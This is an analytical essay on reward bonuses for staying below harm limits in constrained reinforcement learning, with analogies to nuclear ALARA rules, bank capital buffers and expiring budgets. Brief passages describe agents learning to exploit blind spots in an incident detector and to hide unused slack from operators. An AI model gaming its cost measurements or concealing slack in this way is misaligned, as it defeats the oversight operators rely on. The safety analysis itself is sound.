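The slack is never zero, but it shrinks as reward grows. It falls to 20 incidents if reward doubles, 4.4 if reward grows tenfold, and 0.45 if it grows a hundredfold. In these cases the robot gives up between 40 and 45 units of reward by stopping early. When each extra incident adds less reward than the one before, the robot never gives up more than μ. This maximum loss is a fifth of what the robot can ordinarily earn, but only 0.2% of the hundredfold reward. To keep 36 incidents of slack, the operator would have to raise μ in proportion to reward. If μ stays fixed, the formula still guarantees some slack, but the slack can become so small that a detector missing one incident in 200 would put the true number of incidents over the limit.

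The logarithmic bonus removes the jumps. On the straight segment where each incident brings 1 unit of reward, a bonus with μ = 45 leaves a slack of 45, so the robot causes 55 incidents. Doubling the reward halves the slack to 22.5, whereas with the linear bonus all of the slack disappeared at once.

### Barrier methods, where the slack is meant to vanish

The logarithmic term comes from numerical optimisation, where *barrier methods* use it to replace a problem with limits by a series of problems without them. Each solution lies strictly inside the limits, and the software then weakens the barrier and solves again. *Parallel Optimization of Polynomials for Large-scale Problems in Stability and Control* (2017) explains that for convex problems the solutions converge to the optimum of the original problem. For the robot, lowering μ from 45 to 4.5 and then to 0.45 reduces the slack from 36 to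 4.4 and then to 0.45. Raising the reward tenfold and then a hundredfold at the original μ has the same effect, because the slack depends only on the ratio of μ to reward. As rewards grow, an agent's slack therefore shrinks towards zero, as it does by design in a barrier method.

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *IPO*. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds ln(d − C(π))/t to the objective for each constraint, so 1/t corresponds to μ. They show that with m constraints, the result falls short of the constrained optimum by at most m/t, which for one constraint is the bound of μ found above. The proof relies on a step that holds for a curve like the robot's but not in general for neural networks. Unlike a classical barrier method, IPO keeps t fixed during training. The researchers choose t beforehand by binary search, since a larger t gives more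 reward and more cost but slower learning. *CSPO* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a larger t approximates the hard limit better but makes the objective steeper near that limit.

In three simulated tasks with ten training runs each, IPO earned more reward at lower constraint cost than CPO. The most relevant experiment was in Point-Gather, where an agent collects apples among bombs. Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 0.1 to 1 bomb per episode, which was so loose that both algorithms earned about as much as their unconstrained counterparts. CPO ended at about 1 bomb, more than the 0.8 that an untrained agent collected, while IPO went down to about 0.25. Extra bombs brought almost no reward, and the formula predicts large slack where marginal reward is small. Part of the difference may come from the underlying learning algorithms, because IPO builds on PPO and CPO does not.

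The logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so an agent that starts there first needs another rule to bring it below the limit. An untrained agent in Point-Gather was eight times over the original limit of 0.1. The term also amplifies estimation errors near the limit. With μ = 45 and an error of up to 2 incidents in either direction, the charge ranges from 1.18 to 1.32 at a slack of 36, but from 7 to 19 at a slack of 4.4.

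Learning with logarithmic barriers takes so many measurements because of this sensitivity, according to Usmanova and Levy's *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (2025). For convex problems, halving the final error takes about 64 times as many measurements with the barrier method they compare against, and about 16 times as many with their own method, which uses an ordinary multiplier.

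### Enough reward for the least risk

A designer can also swap the two quantities and ask for the least risk that achieves a given reward:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ target

With a target of 120, the robot causes 36 incidents, because 20√36 = 120. If the reward doubles, it needs to cause only 9. Better opportunities now lead to *less* risk, because the robot gains nothing from reward beyond the target. The boundary theorem still applies with the roles of reward and risk exchanged, so the robot stops exactly at its reward target and leaves the rest of the risk budget unused.

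The table compares this design with the three bonuses and with a stricter limit. All five start with a slack of 36:

| Design | Reward halved | Ordinary reward | Reward doubled | Reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 for each unused incident | 84 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 for staying at or below 64 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic bonus, μ = 45 | 58 | 36 | 20 | 4.4 |
| Limit lowered to 64 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
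| Least risk for a reward of 160 | 0, and misses the target | 36 | 84 | 99.4 |

The reward target fails when the task gets harder. If reward halves, the robot would need 256 incidents to earn a reward of 160. The hard limit stops it at 100 incidents, where it earns only 100. A robot with a target takes more risk in bad conditions, when an operator might want more caution, so the limit has to stay. The unused risk budget in good conditions also depends on the operator not raising the target. If reward doubles and the operator raises the target from 120 to 240, the robot goes back to 36 incidents.

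Bohez and colleagues tested this design with the force of the robot's movements as the cost. The agents had to earn an average of at least 0.9 out of 1 per step with as little force as possible. The researchers compared them with agents that maximised task reward alone, and with agents trained on the benchmark's original reward, which already includes a bonus for low force. Each cell shows reward and then force in the second half of an episode:

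| Task | Least force for a reward of 0.9 | Task reward only | Original reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.998 / 0.013 | 1.000 / 1.459 | 0.998 / 0.074 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.998 / 4.5 | 0.993 / 37.3 | 0.999 / 27.0 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.903 / 21.6 | 0.984 / 26.8 | 0.990 / 29.4 |

The standing humanoid used a sixth of the force it used with the built-in bonus, at practically the same reward. In the walking task, where maximizing reward conflicts with minimizing force, the agent slowed down until it was just above its target. The built-in bonus did not reduce force in that task, perhaps because the benchmark combines it with the task reward differently.

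Minitaur also did better with a speed target. With the target set at 0.5 metres per second, it overshot by 0.05 on average and used 143 watts. The best of four fixed penalties, in a version that gave no reward for extra speed, overshot by 0.13 and used 250 watts. No single penalty suited every target speed. An agent trained on targets up to 0.5 fell slightly short when given a target of 0.6, and its power use rose from 361 to 774 watts.

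Agents that learn under a reward target incur the highest penalties early in training. The Minitaur agents raised their power use sharply until they could reach the required speed, and only then began to reduce it. A delivery robot that learned this way on real streets would cause many incidents in that first phase, unless a separate limit applied from the start.

### Agents that aim for a range

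The reversed design still optimises, since it searches for the plan with the lowest measured cost. The SatisfIA project drops optimisation of the outcome because, as *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* explains, it may be impossible to write an objective that would be safe to maximise. The project's agents instead receive an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable results. In the simplest version, described in *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm*, the agent has to make the expected value of one quantity equal to a target.

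Dima and colleagues extend this to several quantities. An operator could ask the robot for an expected reward between 110 and 130 with at most 40 expected incidents. At each step, the agent freely picks a candidate action and looks for others that would balance it. It then chooses at random between the candidate and the balancing actions, with probabilities that keep the expected totals within the aspiration. If the target is 120, and the expected reward is 150 for the candidate and 100 for the balancing action, the agent takes the candidate with probability 0.4. It then works out what it still has to achieve from the state it reaches, and repeats the procedure. If the agent's model of its environment is right, this procedure fulfils, in expectation, any aspiration that some policy can fulfil.

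Such an agent has no reason to approach its limit or to stay away from it, because 40 incidents are as acceptable as 10. Dima and colleagues use the freedom in choosing candidate actions to favour safer ones, such as those that resemble a trusted default policy or avoid states from which a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise against always picking the action that scores as safest, because extreme optimisation of any imperfect measure can have unintended effects. Instead, they give safer actions a higher probability. Random choice helps only if harmful ways of meeting the aspiration are rare.

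The evidence so far is theoretical. Dima and colleagues ran numerical experiments, but they measured how quickly the algorithm finds the required policies, not how much harm the agents cause. The SatisfIA post describes the project as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

### Cutting cost at every update

Some recent algorithms keep lowering cost during training without including a penalty for it in the objective. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) addresses tasks where any violation is unacceptable, so the cost limit is zero. Each update must keep the new policy close to the current one. The algorithm calculates the largest cost reduction possible within that distance, requires the update to achieve a fixed fraction of it, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward.

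Suppose the robot causes 60 incidents and the next update could cut at most 8. With a fraction of 75%, the value Kanwar and colleagues use in their main experiments, the update must cut at least 6. The algorithm looks for the policy with the most reward among the nearby policies with at most 54 incidents. If the fraction were 100%, the algorithm would reduce to CPO.

A slack bonus fixes how much reward offsets a given amount of harm, so a large enough reward can always outweigh the bonus. SB-TRPO fixes no such rate because it uses only the direction in which reward improves, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves its updates unchanged. But the ideal version of the algorithm also keeps reducing harm until it reaches zero, so a delivery robot that can avoid incidents only by parking would eventually park. Kanwar and colleagues say that the method does not directly apply to limits above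 zero.

They compared it with 11 other algorithms on eight tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of zero throughout. Two of the tasks show the range of results:

| Algorithm | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Episodes without violation | Car Circle: reward | Cost | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
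| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 8.7 | 22 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 8.4 | 3.9 | 96% |

In Car Circle, SB-TRPO had the lowest cost of the four and most of the reward. In Point Goal, it still broke the constraint in about a third of episodes. CPO was safer there but did not complete the task. Varying the fraction between 60% and 90% on two tasks traded reward against safety almost linearly, so a designer using SB-TRPO still has to choose how much reward to give up.

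### Does the bonus pay for doing nothing?

A parked robot leaves its whole budget unused, so with β = 2 it collects a bonus of 200 without making a delivery. It could get 250 by driving carefully, but a robot that is still learning may not know how. If its early attempts cause 90 incidents and earn 50, its total with the bonus is 70, far less than it would get by parking. The immobile Minitaur is consistent with this, and CPO's negative rewards in Point Goal suggest that other pressure towards zero cost can have the same effect.

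The simplest remedy is to give the bonus only when the robot does a minimum amount of work, say enough to earn a reward of 100. The operator could also add the bonus after the robot has learned its task, although until then only the limit would restrain it. A logarithmic bonus reduces the problem because most of its incentive to avoid incidents applies close to the limit. Reducing incidents from 64 to zero raises the logarithmic bonus by 46 units, compared with 80 for a linear bonus that also leaves a slack of 36.

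If each incident does 50 units of harm, almost no delivery is worth its risk, so a bonus for unused risk budget that keeps the robot in its depot is working as intended.

### Incidents that the detector misses

The bonus rewards *measured* slack. An incident that the detector misses frees one unit of budget, which is worth 1 unit of reward to the robot under the plain limit and 2 with β = 2. Where the limit does not bind, hiding an incident is worth nothing without the bonus, so the bonus creates a new incentive. The robot does not have to intend any deception, because training will favour streets where the detector works badly if they lead to higher totals.

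Errors that affect all streets equally do much less damage. If the detector misses one incident in five everywhere, a robot with β = 2 in effect faces a penalty of 1.6 per real incident. It causes 39 incidents, of which the detector counts 31, whereas under the plain limit it would cause 125. The unused budget more than covers the missed incidents, as long as reward stays at its ordinary level.

A bonus also makes it harder for a wide search to find a dangerous plan that looks safe. A margin of 10 could not keep out the earlier fast plans, which actually cause 110 incidents and earn 210, once the robot considered a million of them. With β = 2, a fast plan must also beat the total of 250 from careful driving, so its estimate must be below 80. That requires an underestimate of six standard deviations, and the chance that any of a million plans has one is about 0.1%. A limit of 25, which reduces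 the operator's reward by the same amount, would require an underestimate of 17 standard deviations. If reward doubles, the bonus no longer screens out fast plans, and only the hard limit of 100 remains.

Kanwar and colleagues report related evidence on badly measured cost. SB-TRPO normally calculates costs directly from completed episodes. When the researchers added learned predictors of future reward and cost, reward in the Point Button task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, but cost rose from 15 to 36. They attribute this to the reward predictor being fairly accurate while the cost predictor had only rare violations to learn from. An agent trained with a slack bonus and such predictors could have the same problem, because its bonus would depend on the less reliable cost predictor.

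### Choosing the price

The robot's behaviour is sensitive to β. With β = 1 it uses the whole budget, and with β = 4 it causes only 6 incidents and earns 50. An operator who sets β too high or too low by a factor of two can get either result.

If the operator can say how much harm an incident does, they can set β equal to that harm. In the earlier case of graded harm, where each incident does 2 units of harm, a bonus with β = 2 leads the robot to the best number of incidents even if the operator doesn't know the reward curve. If reward doubles, the robot moves to the new best number without any change to β. The resulting loss of slack is correct, because the deliveries are now worth the extra harm. The loss is a failure only if the slack was meant to cover something that does not depend on reward, such as counting errors or a contract with a fixed threshold.

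An operator who cannot say how much reward avoiding harm is worth can still calculate a price that guarantees some slack. Usmanova and Levy show that, with a single smooth constraint and a suitably curved problem, any price at or above the shadow price keeps the agent within the limit, and that the shadow price is at most (R* − R₀) / (d − c₀), the same fraction that capped the loss from a margin. For the robot, this bound is 100/75, or about 1.33, and at that price the robot causes 56 incidents. If reward doubles and the operator recalculates the bound, the price also doubles and the robot still causes 56 incidents.

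Usmanova and Levy's algorithm starts with a high price for safety, then lowers it towards the shadow price in steps small enough to keep every intermediate policy within the limit, so almost no slack remains at the end. An operator who wanted to keep some slack could stop lowering the price at 1.25, which would leave the robot at 64 incidents until its reward changed.

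## What institutions do with limits, buffers and rewards for staying below them

Regulators and governments have applied several of these designs to firms and public bodies for decades. Unlike trained agents, plant managers, bankers and officials have several goals, often stop searching early (like the engineers who left steel beams half used), and can lobby to change a limit. But they have had years to learn what a rule rewards in practice.

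### A duty to go below the radiation limit

US nuclear plants, hospitals and universities that use radioactive material must keep radiation doses within a set limit. They must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when doses are already under that limit. According to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), ALARA has been in force for 50 years, and the radiation dose limit for the general public is 100 millirem a year.

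The second rule follows from the *linear no-threshold model* of radiation harm. Under this model, as AIP (the American Institute of Physics) explains, the added risk of cancer is directly proportional to the dose, however small, so radiation is a graded harm. If radiation did no harm below some threshold, a limit at that threshold would be enough on its own.

What is "reasonably" achievable depends on cost. Where a regulator has put a money value on dose avoided, a plant can calculate the answer. Suppose the value is $5,000 per *person-rem*. A rem is 1,000 millirem, and person-rems are the doses of everyone involved added together. Ten workers are due to repair a valve and would each receive 400 millirem, or 4 person-rem in total. The plant considers three precautions:

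| Precaution | Cost | Dose avoided (person-rem) | Cost per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing the repair on a mock-up | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 |
| Fitting a lead shield | $6,000 | 2 | $3,000 |
| Using a remote-controlled tool | $20,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 |

The plant should rehearse the repair and fit the shield, because each costs less than $5,000 per person-rem avoided, but it should do without the tool. That leaves a total dose of 1 person-rem, or 100 millirem per worker. The calculation works like a linear slack bonus, except that a legal duty takes the place of the reward.

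Like a linear bonus, ALARA also permits more risk when rewards grow. As electricity becomes more valuable, it allows more dose unless the regulator also raises the dollar value of a person-rem. Suppose fitting the shield would keep a one-gigawatt reactor off for five extra minutes. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the lost electricity is worth about $4,200, which brings the shield's total cost to $10,200. The plant values 2 person-rem at only $10,000, so the workers do the repair without the shield. At $30 per megawatt-hour, the plant would still fit it.

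Without an agreed value, plants and inspectors have to argue about what is reasonable. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant quoted by KIRO 7, says ALARA created a "moving target" for regulation. This could happen, for example, if a plant reduces its doses, showing that lower doses are achievable, and inspectors then expect them every year.

### What the United States did to ALARA in 2025 and 2026

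In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider ALARA and the linear model. The order also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning doses below which the law would treat radiation as safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC rejected such limits for lack of scientific evidence and kept the linear model.

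The NRC nevertheless proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA. According to Mondaq, the NRC argues that the present standards leave too much to subjective judgement and lead to overly conservative assessments. The NRC (2026) announced that the proposal would keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Some lower thresholds would rise, however. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports proposed increases in the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material a site releases into air and water. The NRC took comments until 31 August. In July, it expected to finish the rule within months.

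It is less clear whether the Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, has dropped ALARA. In November 2025 the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico quoted an internal memo whose goal was to remove ALARA from all the department's directives and regulations (*Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections*, 2025). Camacho (2026) reported in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* that the energy secretary initialled the memo on 9 January 2026. A week later a spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the standards had not changed "as of now" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*).

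The memo and the denial are compatible if the department had decided on the change but not yet made it. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department had cut mentions of ALARA by March, and KIRO 7 reported in July that the department had stopped using the principle. New department orders for reactors also raise the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2026), which draws on reporting by the broadcaster NPR.

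### Whether doses would rise without it

The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which a site must take more precautions as workers' potential doses approach the limit. This resembles the logarithmic bonus, whose effect is strongest near the limit. It should help keep individual workers from exceeding the limit, but it fits the linear model poorly. Under that model, the expected number of cancers is the same whether ten workers receive 400 millirem each or one receives 4,000. A site can avoid the extra precautions by sharing a job among more people, which doesn't reduce the total dose.

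The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC has confirmed the science behind the linear model while dropping the rule that follows from it. A defender of the proposal can accept the model and still think the harm at very low doses is too small to justify the paperwork. But that argument is about how much weight each unit of dose should get, and a plain limit gives no weight to doses below it.

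The NRC does not expect doses to rise towards the limits, KIRO 7 reports, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Sites must restrict access to these areas and carry out more surveys. If the NRC is right, the boundary theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the agent could earn more by going over the limit. A plant whose cheapest way of working already keeps doses well below the limit will keep them there without ALARA. But regulations require the restricted access and surveys, so this incentive depends on those rules staying in place.

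The same incentives make it hard to tell how much ALARA has achieved. Low doses at a plant could result from the duty to reduce them, from the expense of working in radiation, or from better equipment. The proposed change might eventually help separate these causes. Existing sites may keep their present programmes, according to the American Nuclear Society, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at large existing reactors. Companies designing new reactors have more freedom because they are still deciding how much shielding to install. A comparison between old and new reactors would have to account for differences in design.

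The industry's trade association also promises to keep looking for ways to reduce doses. Nuclear operators are probably less single-minded than a reward-maximising agent, so the promise may hold for some time. But the incentive to abandon it is growing. KIRO 7 links the reforms to an attempt to quadruple US nuclear output, as data centres and artificial intelligence increase demand for electricity.

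### The taxi that has to stay at the station

A bank's *capital* is roughly the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders and can absorb losses. Regulators require a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Because this limit is a minimum, slack is the capital a bank holds above it.

A bank that must hold a minimum reserve at all times cannot spend it in an emergency without breaking the rule. Goodhart (2007), in *Liquidity Risk Management*, illustrates this with a traveller who arrives at a railway station late at night and finds a taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local bylaw requires one taxi to be waiting at the station at all times. Goodhart, an economist then advising the governor of the Bank of England, was writing mainly about *liquidity*, meaning cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly, but he thought the same was at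 least partly true of capital.

He wanted supervisors to apply general principles with discretion. If they had to use fixed ratios, he argued, they also needed a series of increasingly tough sanctions for banks that fell below them. Without one, a supervisor can only overlook a breach or treat it as a disaster.

The bank capital rules written after the financial crisis of 2007–09 contain something like that ladder. Above the minimum, each bank must build up a *buffer* that it may use in bad times. The basic buffer is 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank that uses it has to restrict dividends and some bonuses, and the restrictions are meant to tighten as its capital approaches the minimum. Regulators added these restrictions because banks kept paying shareholders during the crisis. One large British bank paid dividends worth 167% of its losses, according to *Buffer usability and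 cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), a report by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted loans, a minimum capital ratio of 4.5% and a buffer of 2.5%. It holds $7 billion of capital, exactly enough for both, and then loses $1 billion. If it uses the buffer, it can keep lending at a ratio of about 6% and restrict its dividends. If it wants to return to 7% at once without raising new capital, it has to shrink its loans to about $86 billion. Regulators created the buffer so that banks would keep lending after a loss. If many banks shrink their loans instead, borrowers lose credit in the middle of a crisis.

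The buffer is a form of constraint tightening, with a penalty that grows as the bank uses up the buffer instead of a hard stop. Disturbances use it up and later corrections restore it, as with the margin in a tube controller. The pavement robot can correct harmlessly by moving away from the kerb, but a bank may correct its ratio by cutting the lending that the buffer was supposed to protect.

### Whether banks use their buffers

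The pandemic let researchers see which course banks would choose. Among the studies the Basel Committee summarises, Berróspide and colleagues examined 16 US banking groups and about 54,000 firms. Banks whose capital was closer to the top of the buffer held back lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to other banks, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship. Couaillier and colleagues found a larger effect in the euro area, where the quarter of banks with the least room above the buffer reduced credit to companies by about 3.5 points relative to their peers. Firms that depended on those banks borrowed less overall. Duncan and colleagues found no significant relationship across a broad set of US banks.

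The Basel Committee's own analysis, which covered up to 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions between 2017 and 2021, was also inconclusive. Banks with more room above their buffers increased their lending faster, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for each bank's size, profits and funding. One version found that banks with more room lent less during the pandemic. Adding these controls cut the number of observations by a third, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The Committee also thinks the half-yearly data may have missed shorter swings in lending.

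An earlier US system counts a bank as "well capitalised" if its total capital ratio is at least 10%, and restrictions increase in steps below that. At the end of 2005, many banks had ratios just above 10%, and losses during the financial crisis pushed hundreds of them below it. The Basel Committee compared 325 banks that fell to between 8% and 10% with 596 whose lowest ratio was between 10% and 10.5%. The banks that fell below 10% had much weaker loan growth for years afterwards. A second comparison, at an invented threshold of 12%, supported the view that the 10% threshold itself mattered.

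This could have another explanation. The banks that fell below 10% had also lent faster before the crisis, so they may have made worse loans, lost more money on them, and had to shrink even without a threshold. The analysis allowed for size, loan losses and other characteristics, but it couldn't rule this out completely. The clustering just above 10% in 2005 is harder to explain without the threshold, since bad loans would not make banks stop at that particular number.

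Few banks have used the newer buffers. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions that answered a survey reported a total of 26 banks that had done so since 2017, for a median of eight and a half months. Most of these banks were small, and most had fallen into the buffer after losses or operational problems rather than choosing to use it to keep lending.

### How the buffer becomes the new edge

Large euro-area banks do not seem to regard the buffer as softer than the minimum. If they did, raising the minimum should increase their capital targets more than raising the buffer by the same amount. Neither of two studies that the Basel Committee cites found this. In one, the buffer had the stronger effect. In the other, the minimum had no more effect than the buffer, and targets also rose with supervisory guidance that carries no automatic penalty. These banks seem to treat the highest number a supervisor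 has mentioned as their effective limit.

Banks also hold more capital than the buffers call for. Outside the pandemic, the median bank in the Committee's data held 3 to 3.5 percentage points of capital above all its requirements and buffers. An optimising agent would also keep a margin if the quantity being limited fluctuated and crossing the limit carried a large penalty. The robot that stood to lose a payment at 80 incidents aimed for about 69 for this reason. A larger buffer therefore raises the level that banks stay above, and they keep their own margin on top of it.

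Whether that counts as failure depends on what the buffer is for. A bank that treats 7% as its floor is less likely to collapse than one that uses 4.5%, so the buffer protects depositors. It does much less for borrowers in a crisis, because their credit depends on the bank being willing to go below 7%.

Banks may have good reason to stay out of the buffer, because investors seem to prefer banks with more room. Each additional percentage point of room came with a reduction of almost 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the annual price of insuring a bank's debt. The Basel Committee points out that this could reflect a stigma attached to using the buffer or simply a judgement that banks with less capital are riskier. It found no significant sign that the market reaction depended on whether restrictions on dividends began gradually or all at once, so making the penalty less abrupt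 may not be enough to get banks to use the buffer.

Some banks couldn't use the buffer because they also had to meet a separate *leverage ratio*, which sets a minimum for capital relative to total exposures, whatever their risk. In a sample of 144 banks, about 10% would have broken that rule before using any of their buffer. On average, banks in the sample could use 73% of it. Similarly, an engineer who adds a margin to one constraint may be unable to use it if another constraint is tighter.

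Asking banks to use their buffers has had little visible effect. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on buffer usability* (2019) said that buffers are "designed to be usable", and the committee encouraged banks to use them when the pandemic began. Lowering capital requirements seems to work better. The committee found that banks whose requirements fell during the pandemic sustained their lending better, although governments were also supporting borrowers at the time. The evidence was weaker for the one buffer designed to be released under international rules, and few countries had built up that buffer before the pandemic.

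The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) proposes to work towards a single buffer that regulators can release in a crisis and that banks can use without automatic restrictions on dividends. Once regulators released that buffer, the bank with a ratio of 6% would be 1.5 points above the minimum instead of a point below its buffer threshold. The Bank of England adds that banks may need several years to rebuild the buffer, since a bank that expects to replace the capital quickly has little reason to use it.

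The authorities would suspend the buffer requirement during a crisis so that banks could use the capital, but they would have to recognise the crisis in time. Removing the automatic restrictions would also remove some of Goodhart's graduated sanctions, and regulators would have to find another way to stop banks from paying out the released capital to shareholders.

### Reserves that no rule protected

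International regulators set a minimum for bank capital in the 1980s but failed to agree on one for liquidity. Capital ratios, which had been falling, then began to rise, but Goodhart reports that British clearing banks' liquid assets fell from about 30% of their total assets in the 1950s to about 1% in 2007, plus half a percent in cash.

Banks also had other reasons to hold smaller reserves. They had come to rely on short-term borrowing in wholesale markets, and Goodhart thinks they expected the central bank to lend to them in an emergency. That expectation made their own reserves seem unnecessary, much as Chubby's unusual reliability led other services to depend on it. The decline is still a warning that voluntary slack can disappear over a long period. If nuclear workers' doses stay low for several years after ALARA ends, that will not show that they will stay low for decades.

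After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators introduced the *liquidity coverage ratio*, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress. Banks are supposed to let the ratio fall below 100% in a crisis. According to the Basel Committee, some banks acted defensively in March 2020 to stay above 100%, but this did not make the stress worse. Central banks then supplied so much cash that this test of the requirement ended early.

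### Budgets that expire at the end of the year

Most US federal agencies lose money they have not committed by the end of the financial year, so they gain nothing by leaving it unused. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year is 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounts for almost 9% of the annual total. The last month accounts for 16.5%, about twice an even share, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

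The year-end rush is associated with worse projects. In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) report that year-end information technology projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a quality rating below the central value.

Agencies don't know what they will need later in the year, so they have an incentive to keep part of their budget in reserve, as *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* explains. If they turn out not to need the reserve, they have to find a use for it before the deadline, which leads to the year-end rush.

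Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and keeps $10 million for an emergency that happens in one year out of five. In each of the other four years, it can either return the $10 million or spend it on a hurried project worth only $6 million to the public. Returning the money would be better for taxpayers, but the agency gets nothing for doing so, so it buys the project. If it could carry the money over, the $10 million would serve as next year's reserve, and the agency could properly plan how to spend all of next year's $100 million.

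A robot with an expiring risk budget would behave similarly. If it saved six of its ten weekly incidents for a Saturday rush that never came, it would use them on Sunday for deliveries worth very little. Carrying incidents over would prevent that waste, but it would also let the robot concentrate harm in a single week, as in the holiday example. Carrying money over rarely has this drawback, because a large purchase after several small ones usually harms nobody.

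One federal agency is already allowed to carry over unused funds for information technology. Liebman and Mahoney found neither a year-end spike in its IT spending nor a drop in quality. In their model, carry-over would raise welfare by up to 13%, and intermediate policies would achieve a large part of that gain.

A single agency is weak evidence, since it may have better buyers or simpler projects than the others. Late budgets could also add to the rush, because an agency that gets its money in January has only nine months to use it. The agency with carry-over may get its money late too, but it can let the work run into the next year. The fall in quality at the other agencies still suggests that the deadline harms quality, whatever causes the delay.

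Agency officials have no profit to maximise, but their spending looks much like that of an agent that does not value slack. They also plan more than a year ahead. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that carry-over would require Congress to commit to preserving the saved amounts in later budgets, because agencies would otherwise probably refuse it. An official who saves $10 million and loses $10 million from the next budget has gained nothing and has revealed that the agency can manage with less. A trained agent would learn to hide its slack in this way only if its reward also covered the period after the operator tightened its limit.
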